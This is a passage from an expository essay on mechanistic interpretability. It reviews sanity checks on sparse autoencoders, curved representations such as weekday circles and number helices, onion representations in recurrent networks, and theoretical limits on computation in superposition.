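A stable, interpretable dictionary could still reflect the text more than the network that processed it. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. As Gerasimov and colleagues describe the result, automatic interpretation still gave the latents plausible descriptions. This makes sense because even a random transformer passes on information about which token it received, and words already have meanings. An interpretable latent is therefore poor evidence of a learned computation.

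In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest. Another did the same with the encoder directions. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the usual benchmarks measure whether an SAE has found real features, fully trained SAEs should score far higher than any of these.

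For SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen version came close to the fully trained one on every measure. Its explained variance (the proportion of variation in activations that the reconstruction captures) was 0.79, compared with 0.85, and its latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. On RAVEL, a test of editing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, it matched or slightly outperformed the fully trained SAE.

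However, each latent in the soft-frozen SAE could still learn a great deal about an atom. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given direction. The SAE's good scores therefore don't show that learning made no difference.

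Fixing the directions completely is a cleaner test, and it widened the gap. With a fixed decoder, explained variance dropped to 0.58, and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Yet the best single latent for a concept such as sentiment identified it with 70 per cent accuracy at one sparsity setting, the same as in the fully trained SAE. With 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, which seems right. High scores on these benchmarks don't show that an SAE has found a model's atoms, though the results leave open whether such atoms exist.

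Ordinary linear probes are a tougher standard. If a network has an atom for a concept, a probe trained on labelled examples and a latent that has found the atom should both be able to detect the concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report in *SynthSAEBench* that SAEs did worse than logistic regression, a standard kind of linear probe, in a 2025 comparison by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues cite further negative results from 2025 on practical tasks, including some from Google DeepMind.

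Probes have an advantage over SAEs because they are trained on labels for the concept. Even so, the comparison is a problem for anyone who hopes to read a model's concepts off its SAE, because the probe shows that the information is present in linear form and the SAE has not isolated it. The evidence is ambiguous for the strong version, since the SAE may have missed one of the network's features, or the probe may have found a direction that predicts a human label but that the network doesn't use as a separate variable.

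### Dictionaries tested on known features

Researchers can check an SAE's latents against the true atoms only on artificial activations, because nobody has a list of the true atoms for a real network. Korznikov and colleagues generated such activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, so the strong version's central claim was true of the data by construction. They gave four kinds of SAE the right number of latents and the right level of sparsity.

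When all features were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three kinds recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents per batch rather than per input, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems likely in real models, top-k recovered 43 per cent and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common ones.

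This test was severe because the features interfered strongly. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so 19 other active features shift the measured strength of any one feature by about 0.44, when its actual strength is around 1. Top-k succeeded when features were equally common, so that case was solvable, but interference may be milder in a larger space.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger and more realistic benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. The same estimate gives a disturbance of about 0.2. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents, reasoning that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features to find.

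Each latent's score was its F1 at detecting the closest true feature, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Matryoshka SAEs did best, reaching about 0.88. They are trained to reconstruct each activation from the first few latents alone, then from successively larger groups, so the first latents tend to learn general features. Logistic regression probes, trained on the same activations with the true labels, averaged 0.974. SAEs therefore detect features less accurately than probes even when every feature is an atom, so the same gap in a language model is no evidence that the model's features aren't atoms.

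Reconstruction was again a misleading measure of feature quality. Matryoshka SAEs found the best features but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each from the activation before choosing the next, reconstructed best but found poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained even more of the variance, but its latents moved further from the true directions. It improved its reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between features. A more sophisticated encoder may therefore make an SAE worse at finding atoms.

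Some of the remaining errors occur because the SAE has too few latents. With a quarter as many latents as there are features, an SAE can reduce its error by mixing several features into one latent, particularly if they often occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't consider this a flaw in the test, because they think SAEs for language models will always have too few latents and should work anyway.

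Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the design and training of SAEs and "not in the representation hypothesis". Their experiment supports the first claim well. SAEs fail in familiar ways even on data that fits the hypothesis perfectly, so the same failures in a language model are only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The second claim goes further than the experiment, which included no data that violated the hypothesis. If SAEs trained on curved features or other formats failed in the same ways, we couldn't use those failures to infer which kind of data a language model's activations resemble. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose building such datasets and checking which best reproduces the behavior of SAEs on real models.

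## Are circular and curved representations counterexamples?

Comparing dictionaries can't settle whether all of a model's features are directions, but researchers have found individual features that don't seem to be. In several language models, the days of the week lie on a circle and numbers on a helix, which counts against the claim that every feature has a single direction. Some small recurrent networks store a list by giving each position its own vector magnitude. That counts against the more basic claim that features add and scale (mathematical linearity), so it would be a more serious problem for the hypothesis if it turned out to be common.

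### Days of the week on a circle

Like the wind, a circular feature can always be described as two one-dimensional ones, so anyone who claims that it is a single feature has to give a reason for not splitting it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, offer a statistical reason. (Joshua Engels later led the study of nonlinear SAE error as well.)

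They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the axes divides its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions. The feature is *separable* if

$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b),$$

so that knowing $a$ tells us nothing about $b$. The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example. The feature is a *mixture* if $a$ and $b$ belong to different inputs and are never active together, as with breeds of dog that each have their own direction. An *irreducible* feature is neither separable nor a mixture.

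A full circle around the origin is irreducible. Its two coordinates aren't independent, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, since a circle looks the same from every angle. Its points also don't divide into groups that each lie along a line. With only seven points, irreducibility is less clear-cut, because a line can pass through two of them. But if the plane held two features that never occurred together, one of the two axes would contain at least half of the points, which is more than the two a line can pass through.

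Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each condition. They measure separability by searching for the rotation at which the two coordinates share the least information, and they test for mixtures by searching for the narrow band that contains the largest share of the points.

They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidates. An SAE could describe the plane of the circle with a few atoms along its axes, but most days of the week would then need two active latents. If each day has its own atom, one active latent is enough, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger set of atoms. The directions of neighbouring days on a regular seven-point circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62, far higher than that of unrelated atoms. Grouping atoms with similar directions may therefore recover the whole circle.

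Engels and colleagues sorted the atoms of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. The days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two measures. When they combined the measures differently, the months fell to 105th, so the scores are more useful for finding candidates than for deciding whether a feature is irreducible. They also found circles for days and months in the larger Mistral 7B.

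A circle would be a convenient format for calendar arithmetic. Number the days from Monday (0) to Sunday (6), and place day $k$ at the angle $2\pi k/7$, so that each day is about 51.4 degrees further round. Saturday is day 5, at $(-0.223, -0.975)$. Moving two days ahead means turning by 102.9 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.223 & -0.975 \\ 0.975 & -0.223 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.223 \\ -0.975 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

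which is Monday. The same turn works from any starting day. On a straight line, $5 + 2$ would give 7, and the network would need another step to get back to 0. The turn also needs the whole plane, because each new coordinate depends on both of the old ones.

Engels and colleagues gave the models 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would produce, although its activations also contain the circles. A circle in a model's activations therefore doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

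The researchers tested whether the two larger models' answers depend on the circle. They trained a linear map from the activation on the day's token to the circle's two coordinates. Then they moved the activation to the point for a different day. They also replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions, so that the later layers could get the day only from the circle.

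In the early layers of both models, this intervention worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing the five directions along which the activations varied most. At layer 8 of Mistral, it gave average log-odds of 2.58 in favour of the new day's answer over the original one, or about 13 to 1. Using the plane found from the SAE clusters gave 2.01, or about 7 to 1.

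The SAE's plane also carried over better between layers. When Engels and colleagues applied the layer 8 planes at layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave log-odds of 2.32, while the trained plane left the two answers about equally likely. This is some evidence that the SAE's plane is one the model uses, not just one that happened to suit the training questions. The interventions show that later layers read the day from the circle, but not that those layers then rotate it.

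### Numbers, years and line lengths

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, follow a calculation further. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. In all three, the activation for a number $a$ is close to a generalised helix,

$$h_a \approx C\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right)^{\!\top},$$

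with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where $C$ is a fixed matrix. The first term is an ordinary number line. Each pair of cosine and sine terms is a circle on which the number goes round once per period, so the circle of period 10 tracks the last digit and the circle of period 2 tracks whether the number is odd.

A network can add 28 to 37 by rotating each circle. On the circle of period 10, 37 is seven tenths of the way round. Adding 28 moves it another eight tenths, past the start to five tenths, so the last digit of the answer is 5. On the circle of period 100, 0.37 of a turn plus 0.28 makes 0.65, or 65. That circle would be enough by itself if the network could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the network uses the shorter periods to distinguish them.

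Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing GPT-J's real activation for $a$ with the helix's nine-term approximation of it. This restored 86 per cent of the real activation's effect on the correct answer, compared with 74 per cent for the nine directions of greatest variance and 37 per cent for a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the same numbers in random order had no such effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the formula's success.

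They also traced the addition through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 construct the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. At some layers, inserting the nine-term helix for $a + b$ worked better than inserting the 27 directions of greatest variance.

The helix only partly explains how these models handle numbers. It did worse than the directions of greatest variance on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. Nikankin and colleagues also argued in 2024 that models do arithmetic using many neuron-level heuristics rather than a single algorithm.

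Kantamneni and Tegmark count the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis. Whether it is depends on which form one means. The columns of $C$ are nine fixed directions, mostly at right angles to each other, so each term of the helix has its own direction even though the number as a whole doesn't. A defender of the hypothesis could call these directions nine features, but they would be odd ones, since nearly all of them are active for every number and a single variable determines them all.

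Other curves are less regular. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes a general account of how a curve relates to the feature it represents. A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or a surface, that may bend through a higher-dimensional space. The paper defines a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two. An atomic feature has only one value, the days of the week are seven values around a ring, and the years of a century form an interval.

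Modell and colleagues assume that each value corresponds to one point on the manifold, that this point moves continuously as the value changes, and that the cosine similarity of nearby points depends only on the distance between their values. They prove that distances measured along the manifold are then proportional to distances between the values. Straight-line distances may not be proportional, because the manifold can bend back towards itself.

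Modell and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-2's representations of years. The years were almost perfectly ordered along the curve (a rank correlation above 0.99), but the distances between them didn't match the number of years separating them. The distances did match, with a correlation of 0.99, when they placed each year at $\ln(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. It seems natural for a model to make finer distinctions between recent years, which people write about more, but Modell and colleagues tried the logarithm only after the ordinary scale had failed. The idea still needs to be tested on other features.

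Bending a timeline into another dimension lets a network compute more functions of time with a single dot product. Suppose that time, $z$, runs from 0 to 1 along a straight line. Any dot product with a point on the line can only rise or fall steadily with $z$, so no neuron can respond most strongly to the middle. If the network instead represents $z$ as $(z, z^2)$, a neuron with weights $(1, -1)$ computes $z - z^2$, which is largest at $z = 0.5$. Modell and colleagues found that Mistral's weekday and month circles also bend into a third dimension, which two-dimensional plots had not shown. Anthropic had warned in a 2024 note that the dimensions that look like noise around a clean circle may be needed to get the distances right.

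Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, describe a curve of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, the model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. Its input tokens vary in length, so it has to track how many characters are in the current line. It represents this count as a point on the curve, and a family of sparse features divides the curve into overlapping stretches.

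Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate how much of the line is left. In a simplified version, the count $i$ and the line width $k$ lie on the same circle at angles $i\varphi$ and $k\varphi$. Their dot product is $\cos((i-k)\varphi)$, which is largest when the line is full. If a head first turns the count by $5\varphi$, the dot product becomes $\cos((i+5-k)\varphi)$ and is largest five characters before the end. Several heads that turn the count by different amounts could locate the end quite precisely.

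To make the final decision about whether the next word fits, the model represents its estimates of the space left and the word's length at right angles to each other. With these estimates as axes, the cases where the word fits lie on one side of a straight line, so a single dot product can separate them from the cases where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed parts of this account by intervening on the activations. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

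T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, an informal follow-up on open models, found SAE latents that are each most active around one position in the line. Their automatically generated descriptions often missed their role in counting. Someone who examined these latents one at a time could therefore think they were unrelated and miss the count they represent together.

### Storing order as size

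In all these cases, a feature takes up more than one dimension, but its vectors could still add and scale. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation that doesn't follow these rules. They trained gated recurrent networks (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep all their memory in a single vector, the state. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order, receiving each token it produced as its next input.

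Take two tokens, $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$, and suppose that a network stores the first token of a list at full length and the second at 0.4 of its length:

$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2.$$

The list AB gives $(1, 0.4)$, BA gives $(0.4, 1)$, AA gives $(1.4, 0)$ and BB gives $(0, 1.4)$. To repeat AB, the network outputs A, which has the larger coordinate. It then subtracts A at full length, which leaves $(0, 0.4)$, and outputs B. For AA, the subtraction leaves $(0.4, 0)$, so it outputs A again. Longer lists work the same way, with the third token at 0.16 of its length and so on. The tokens after any given one add up to at most 0.67 times its length, so they can't outweigh it.

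The second token has no direction of its own. The four states lie on one line in the order BB, BA, AB, AA, so the second token alternates between B and A along it. A linear classifier can cut the line only once, so it must get the second token wrong for at least one of the four lists. Csordás and colleagues call these *onion representations* because the network has to remove each token's contribution before it can decode the next token. They built a toy model with this scale of 0.4, and it learned the task perfectly in all five training runs.

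To test whether real GRUs use such a format, they tried to replace tokens in the finished state using three methods. The first assumed that each position had its own subspace (a reserved set of dimensions), and the second that each pair of neighbouring tokens did. The third assumed the onion format, and added the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, multiplied by a learned scale for that position. In the example, changing AB to AA means adding $0.4\,(A - B) = (0.4, -0.4)$, so the state becomes $(1.4, 0)$. The table shows how often the edited state produced the intended list.

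| Size of the state | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair of neighbours | Scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated lists with at least 95 per cent accuracy, so they held the information that the linear methods failed to find. When Csordás and colleagues fixed how the scale changed with position instead of learning it, the third method's accuracy dropped to 21 per cent. Ordinary probes also failed. On networks with 64 dimensions, a linear probe recovered the whole list 1 per cent of the time and a nonlinear probe 4 per cent, but a probe that removed one token at a time recovered it 97 per cent of the time.

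The third column of results isn't enough to identify an onion representation, since the scaling method also worked on large networks that had a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think the method can imitate the effect of the gates closing in those networks (gates control how much of each new token enters the state). The evidence for onions comes from the small networks, where only the scaling method worked. As a control, the researchers trained networks that didn't receive their own output while repeating the list, and so couldn't peel. At 64 dimensions, a linear probe recovered 89 per cent of lists from these networks, so linear methods can work at this size when the format is linear.

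Onions satisfy one of the two rules of mathematical linearity, addition, but not the other, scaling. The state for AB is the sum of the vectors for "A in first place", $(1, 0)$, and "B in second place", $(0, 0.4)$. But multiplying the vector for "A in second place" by 2.5 gives "A in first place", not a stronger version of the same feature. A defender could point out that the state is still a sparse sum of token directions, with A's direction at strength 1.4 in the list AA. But that one number records every position that A occupies, and the strong version requires each atom to stand for one variable.

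The onion is a counterexample to the strong version as a claim about all neural networks, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. Only the outermost token is readable at any moment, so the onion suits lists that a network needs in order, and Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that it can't serve as a general memory. In their experiments, large enough networks used linear formats. A transformer also keeps a separate activation for every token and can read it later, so it has less need to pack a list into one vector. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar formats might appear in language models, which have to fit a huge number of features into a relatively small residual stream, but they didn't test any transformers.

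### Rays and correlations

Olah argues that circular representations are still mathematically linear, because a manifold is a continuous family of rays, each with a fixed meaning. The weekday results fit this well. In the clusters that Engels and colleagues found, the activations usually varied most along a direction of overall intensity, with the circle in the next two dimensions. The whole shape is closer to a cone, with each day on its own ray from the tip. When they moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, the day the model used depended on the angle. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in Olah's sense.

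This reply gives up one-dimensionality, and it doesn't help with the onion, where two points on the same ray mean different things.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer a reply that could save one-dimensionality too. They argue that a circle can appear because one-dimensional features are correlated. Suppose a network has a separate yes-or-no feature for each month, and that the covariance of any two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the covariance matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves:

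$$v_j = \cos\frac{2\pi n j}{12} \quad\text{and}\quad v_j = \sin\frac{2\pi n j}{12}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, 12.$$

If neighbouring months appear together in text most often, the two slowest waves ($n = 1$) capture the most difference between months. A network limited to two dimensions therefore represents the months best by keeping those two waves, which places month $j$ at $(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12}, \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12})$. The twelve months then form a circle, although each is still an atom with its own fixed direction.

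Prieto and colleagues tested this with an autoencoder that compressed the presence or absence of 10,000 words in passages of text into 1,000 numbers. The vectors for the months formed a circle in calendar order, and a linear decoder recovered which months were present with an $R^2$ of 0.98. "Christmas" lay near "December", and each helped the network reconstruct the other. This is the kind of helpful overlap that Vompa mentions.

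The circle also depended on how many dimensions the network had. In a smaller experiment with twelve cyclically correlated features, a network with a ReLU arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it stored them as pairs of opposite directions. With twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension and the circle disappeared.

However, the same researchers found circles and maps that correlations can't explain. They trained one network on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and a second to compute the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no two numbers or cities occurred together more often than others. The addition network still learned a circle, and the city network learned a map. A linear probe on the city network predicted the coordinates of cities the probe hadn't been trained on with an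 $R^2$ of 0.98.

Prieto and colleagues call these *value-coding* features, because the network represents the value of a continuous variable rather than the presence of a word or concept. They checked that the networks used them by replacing all the other dimensions, more than 90 per cent of the total, with their averages. Accuracy fell only from 98 to 93 per cent on the map task and from 100 to 94 per cent on addition. When they removed the value-coding dimensions instead, accuracy fell to 22 per cent on the map task and 3 per cent on addition.

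Value-coding features don't fit the view that a network represents a list of things that are each present or absent. They don't clearly violate linearity, though, since Prieto and colleagues define them as variables that a linear readout can recover. Longitude and latitude can each have a direction, as can the sine and cosine of an angle.

### A curve in use, or atoms in a ring?

Prieto and colleagues suggest testing whether a shape comes from correlations by checking whether it matches how often its features occur together. This is a good way to find the shape's origin, but it reveals little about whether the network uses the shape. The weekday circle in GPT-2 may well come from correlations, since the model can't do the weekday task. The circles in Mistral and Llama may also come from correlations, and later layers may still have learned to calculate with them.

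Several results that seem to show a continuous curve would also occur with seven separate atoms arranged in a ring. If later layers compared the activation with each atom and chose the largest dot product, they would divide the plane into seven wedges, and the chosen day would depend only on the angle, as it did in Mistral. Swapping one day for another would also work.

Intermediate values are better evidence, though not conclusive. Engels and colleagues found an example similar to Olah's "midnight on Tuesday" in layer 30 of Mistral, where the representation of "very late on Monday" moved towards Tuesday and that of "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday. But a mixture of the atoms for Monday and Tuesday would also lie between the two days.

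The two accounts differ more clearly in what the next step has to do. With separate atoms, a network could need a rule for each of the 49 combinations of a day and a number of days. With a curve, it can use the same formula for all of them:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

and similarly for the sine. Researchers can look for these products in the MLPs, or fit the operation to some combinations and see whether it predicts the effect of interventions on the rest. They can also check that values they left out when fitting the curve fall in the right places. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this for numbers, and found that they did.

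By these standards, the number helix and the character-count curve are the best examples of curves that language models compute with, because researchers traced how later components transform both curves. The weekday circle is a weaker example. There is good evidence that the models read it, but the interventions don't show how the models calculate the answer.

Even the helix could technically satisfy the strong version if each sine and cosine were listed as an atom. But an SAE is unlikely to learn those atoms, because it can keep fewer latents active on each input by giving each stretch of the curve its own atom. It might then need dozens of atoms for the years of a century, although the curve takes up only a few dimensions. Modell and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the splitting seen when a dictionary is enlarged. If so, some of the new latents are finer divisions of a curve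 that a smaller dictionary had already covered.

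## How can a layer compute with more features than it has neurons?

Under the strong feature hypothesis, a network works only with its features, so each layer has to compute the strengths of new features from the strengths of earlier ones, possibly for far more features than the layer has neurons. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained only had to store features and return them, not compute new ones.

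The simplest computation is a logical AND. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, for example, studies a network that has to recognise valid pairs of first name and surname. A single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, can compute the AND of one pair of features, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron.

### Features that survive another layer

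In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) begin by distinguishing two standards for how well a layer can read a feature from its inputs. A yes-or-no feature is *linearly separable* if some dot product with the activation is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent. It is *ε-linear* if the dot product with some fixed vector $r_k$ (plus a constant if necessary) is within $\varepsilon$ of 1 whenever the feature is present and within $\varepsilon$ of 0 whenever it is absent. Garg and colleagues call this second condition linear accessibility. The triangle of three features in a plane doesn't meet it for small $\varepsilon$, because the triangle needs a ReLU to remove its negative readings.

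Even when features are separable, activations can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between present and absent. Hänni and colleagues imagine activations that fill a square, with coordinates from $-1$ to 1, where each feature is present if its coordinate is positive. The point $(0.001, 0.5)$ has both features and $(-0.001, 0.5)$ has only one. To output 1 for the first point and 0 for the second, the next layer would need a slope of 500. Closer points would need a steeper slope, so no network with fixed weights can do this for every such pair.

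Hänni and colleagues conclude that no MLP layer can make the AND of these features even linearly separable, but this goes too far. Three neurons can compute

$$\min(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

which is positive exactly when both features are present. The layer can't keep the two cases a fixed distance apart, though, so the slightest noise may change the answer.

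Each reading of an ε-linear feature is off by less than $\varepsilon$, so the sum of two readings is off by less than $2\varepsilon$. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(r_1 \cdot h + r_2 \cdot h - 1)$ is within $2\varepsilon$ of the correct AND. The next layer can read the result in the same way, but the error bound doubles with each layer. Starting from 0.01, it reaches 0.64 after six layers, which is too large to tell 0 from 1. A deep network therefore also needs some way to reduce errors.

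### Every pair at once

Hänni and colleagues set a task they call the *universal AND*. The input is $m$ yes-or-no features, of which at most $s$ are active, and the layer must make the AND of every pair readable. In their solution, each neuron reads each input with probability $p$, always with weight 1, and ignores the rest. If $S_n$ is the random set of inputs that neuron $n$ reads, its output is

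$$a_n = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k \in S_n} x_k - 1\Big).$$

To find out whether $i$ and $j$ are both active, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

With 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and $p = 0.05$, any two inputs $i$ and $j$ share about 25 neurons. If only $i$ and $j$ are active, each shared neuron receives a sum of 2 and outputs 1, so the average over the shared neurons is exactly 1. Every other neuron is connected to at most one of the two, so it receives at most 1 and outputs 0.

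Now a third feature, $k$, becomes active. If one of the 25 neurons also reads $k$, it outputs 2, and the average rises to 26/25, or 1.04. The extra feature also affects pairs whose reading should be 0. For $i$ and an absent feature $q$, a neuron that reads both should output 0, but it outputs 1 if it also reads one of $j$ and $k$, and 2 if it reads both. The table gives the expected readings for $p = 0.05$.

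| Pair being read | 2 features active in all | 3 active | 10 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members active | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| One member active | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Neither active | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.10 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer in all these cases. But with 12 active features, the average reading for a pair with one active member is 0.55, so the threshold fails.

The error in this construction is systematic. When only the features $i$, $j$ and $k$ are active, a neuron that reads all three would output 3, one for each pair, if the activation were the sum of a direction for each AND. It outputs 2, so the activation is the sum of the three pair directions minus a direction for the triple. An SAE might give this triple its own latent, although the network was only meant to compute pairs.

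To guarantee an error bound for every pair and every sparse input, Hänni and colleagues set $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of neurons. Two inputs then share about $\log^4 m$ neurons, and only about $\log^6 m/\sqrt d$ of those also read a given third input. With $s$ fixed, the error is at most on the order of $\log^4 m/\sqrt d$, so keeping it below $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ neurons.

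That grows far more slowly than $m^2/2$, the number of pairs, but because of the eighth power, the construction saves neurons only in very large networks. If the unstated constant were 1 and the logarithms natural, then even for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it would need fewer neurons than the one-per-pair solution only above about 33,000 features. The 10,000-neuron example needs fewer neurons because it is only meant to work for typical pairs.

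### Superposed inputs and deep circuits

In a real network, the inputs to a layer would also be in superposition. Hänni and colleagues handle this by having each neuron first read its inputs from nearly orthogonal directions. The extra interference raises the required number of neurons to about $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. In their abstract, they give a larger figure for the same task, about $m^{2/3}$, which is the width their deep circuits need.

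To stop errors from growing with depth, they follow each AND layer with an *error-correction* layer, which makes small errors in reading the features smaller. This works as long as $m$ is no more than about $d^{1.5}$. A network of width about $m^{2/3}s^2$ can then carry out a circuit of $L$ logical steps in $2L$ layers. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which at most $s$ features are active at every step.

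If language models correct errors in this way, changes to an activation should have little effect on the output until they exceed a threshold. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found such plateaus in GPT-2 small in 2023. Hänni and colleagues count this as weak evidence for error correction, which seems about right because plateaus could have other causes.

A layer can also make ANDs readable without any training, for example when its neurons have no bias and random weights from a standard normal distribution. Some neurons have weights of the same sign for features $i$ and $j$, and the rest have weights of opposite signs. When both features are active, the same-sign neurons output 0.80 on average and the others 0.33, because opposite weights partly cancel. When only one is active, both groups average 0.40. The difference between the group averages is therefore 0.47 if both features are active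 and zero otherwise, so a linear readout can scale it to give the AND. Hänni and colleagues prove that this works for all pairs at once if the layer is wide enough.

So a probe can find the AND of two features in a layer that never learned to compute it, and that no later layer uses. Hänni and colleagues warn that some of the features SAEs find may be of this kind. (The same effect helps to explain why probes can read the XOR of unrelated features.)

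### Computing costs more than storing

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to prove that a layer can compute only a limited number of features. A fixed architecture needs different parameters for each task it can perform, so the parameters must contain enough bits to distinguish the tasks.

By this measure, even renaming features takes many weights. Suppose a layer has to map a million input features to a million output features according to some permutation. There are $1{,}000{,}000!$ permutations, and specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, or a square matrix about 1,520 neurons wide. Storing and reading a million features takes only about 306 dimensions by Vompa's formula, when two are active at a time.

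In general, computing $m'$ output features, whether by permuting the inputs or by taking ANDs of chosen pairs, requires on the order of $m'\log m'$ parameters. If each parameter has a constant number of bits and the network consists of a few square matrices, this takes at least about $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons per layer. The bound holds even if the network gives wrong answers on a small enough fixed fraction of its inputs. It is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

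Equivalently, $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features, though they can store exponentially many in $n$. This makes the strong version's list of atoms more manageable. Hänni and colleagues also put the likely limit at roughly the square of the width, and suggest that SAE dictionaries should grow at the same rate. For GPT-2 small, the square is about 590,000, six times the size of the largest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained on it. The model could compute far fewer features than this limit allows.

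The universal AND is consistent with this limit, even though it computes about $m^2/2$ features with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of $\log m$. It always computes the AND of every pair, so the network doesn't have to store a choice of pairs. That choice is made when the result is read out, and Hänni and colleagues don't count the weights this takes. Adler and Shavit, by contrast, require the layer itself to deliver the chosen outputs in superposition, ready for the next layer.

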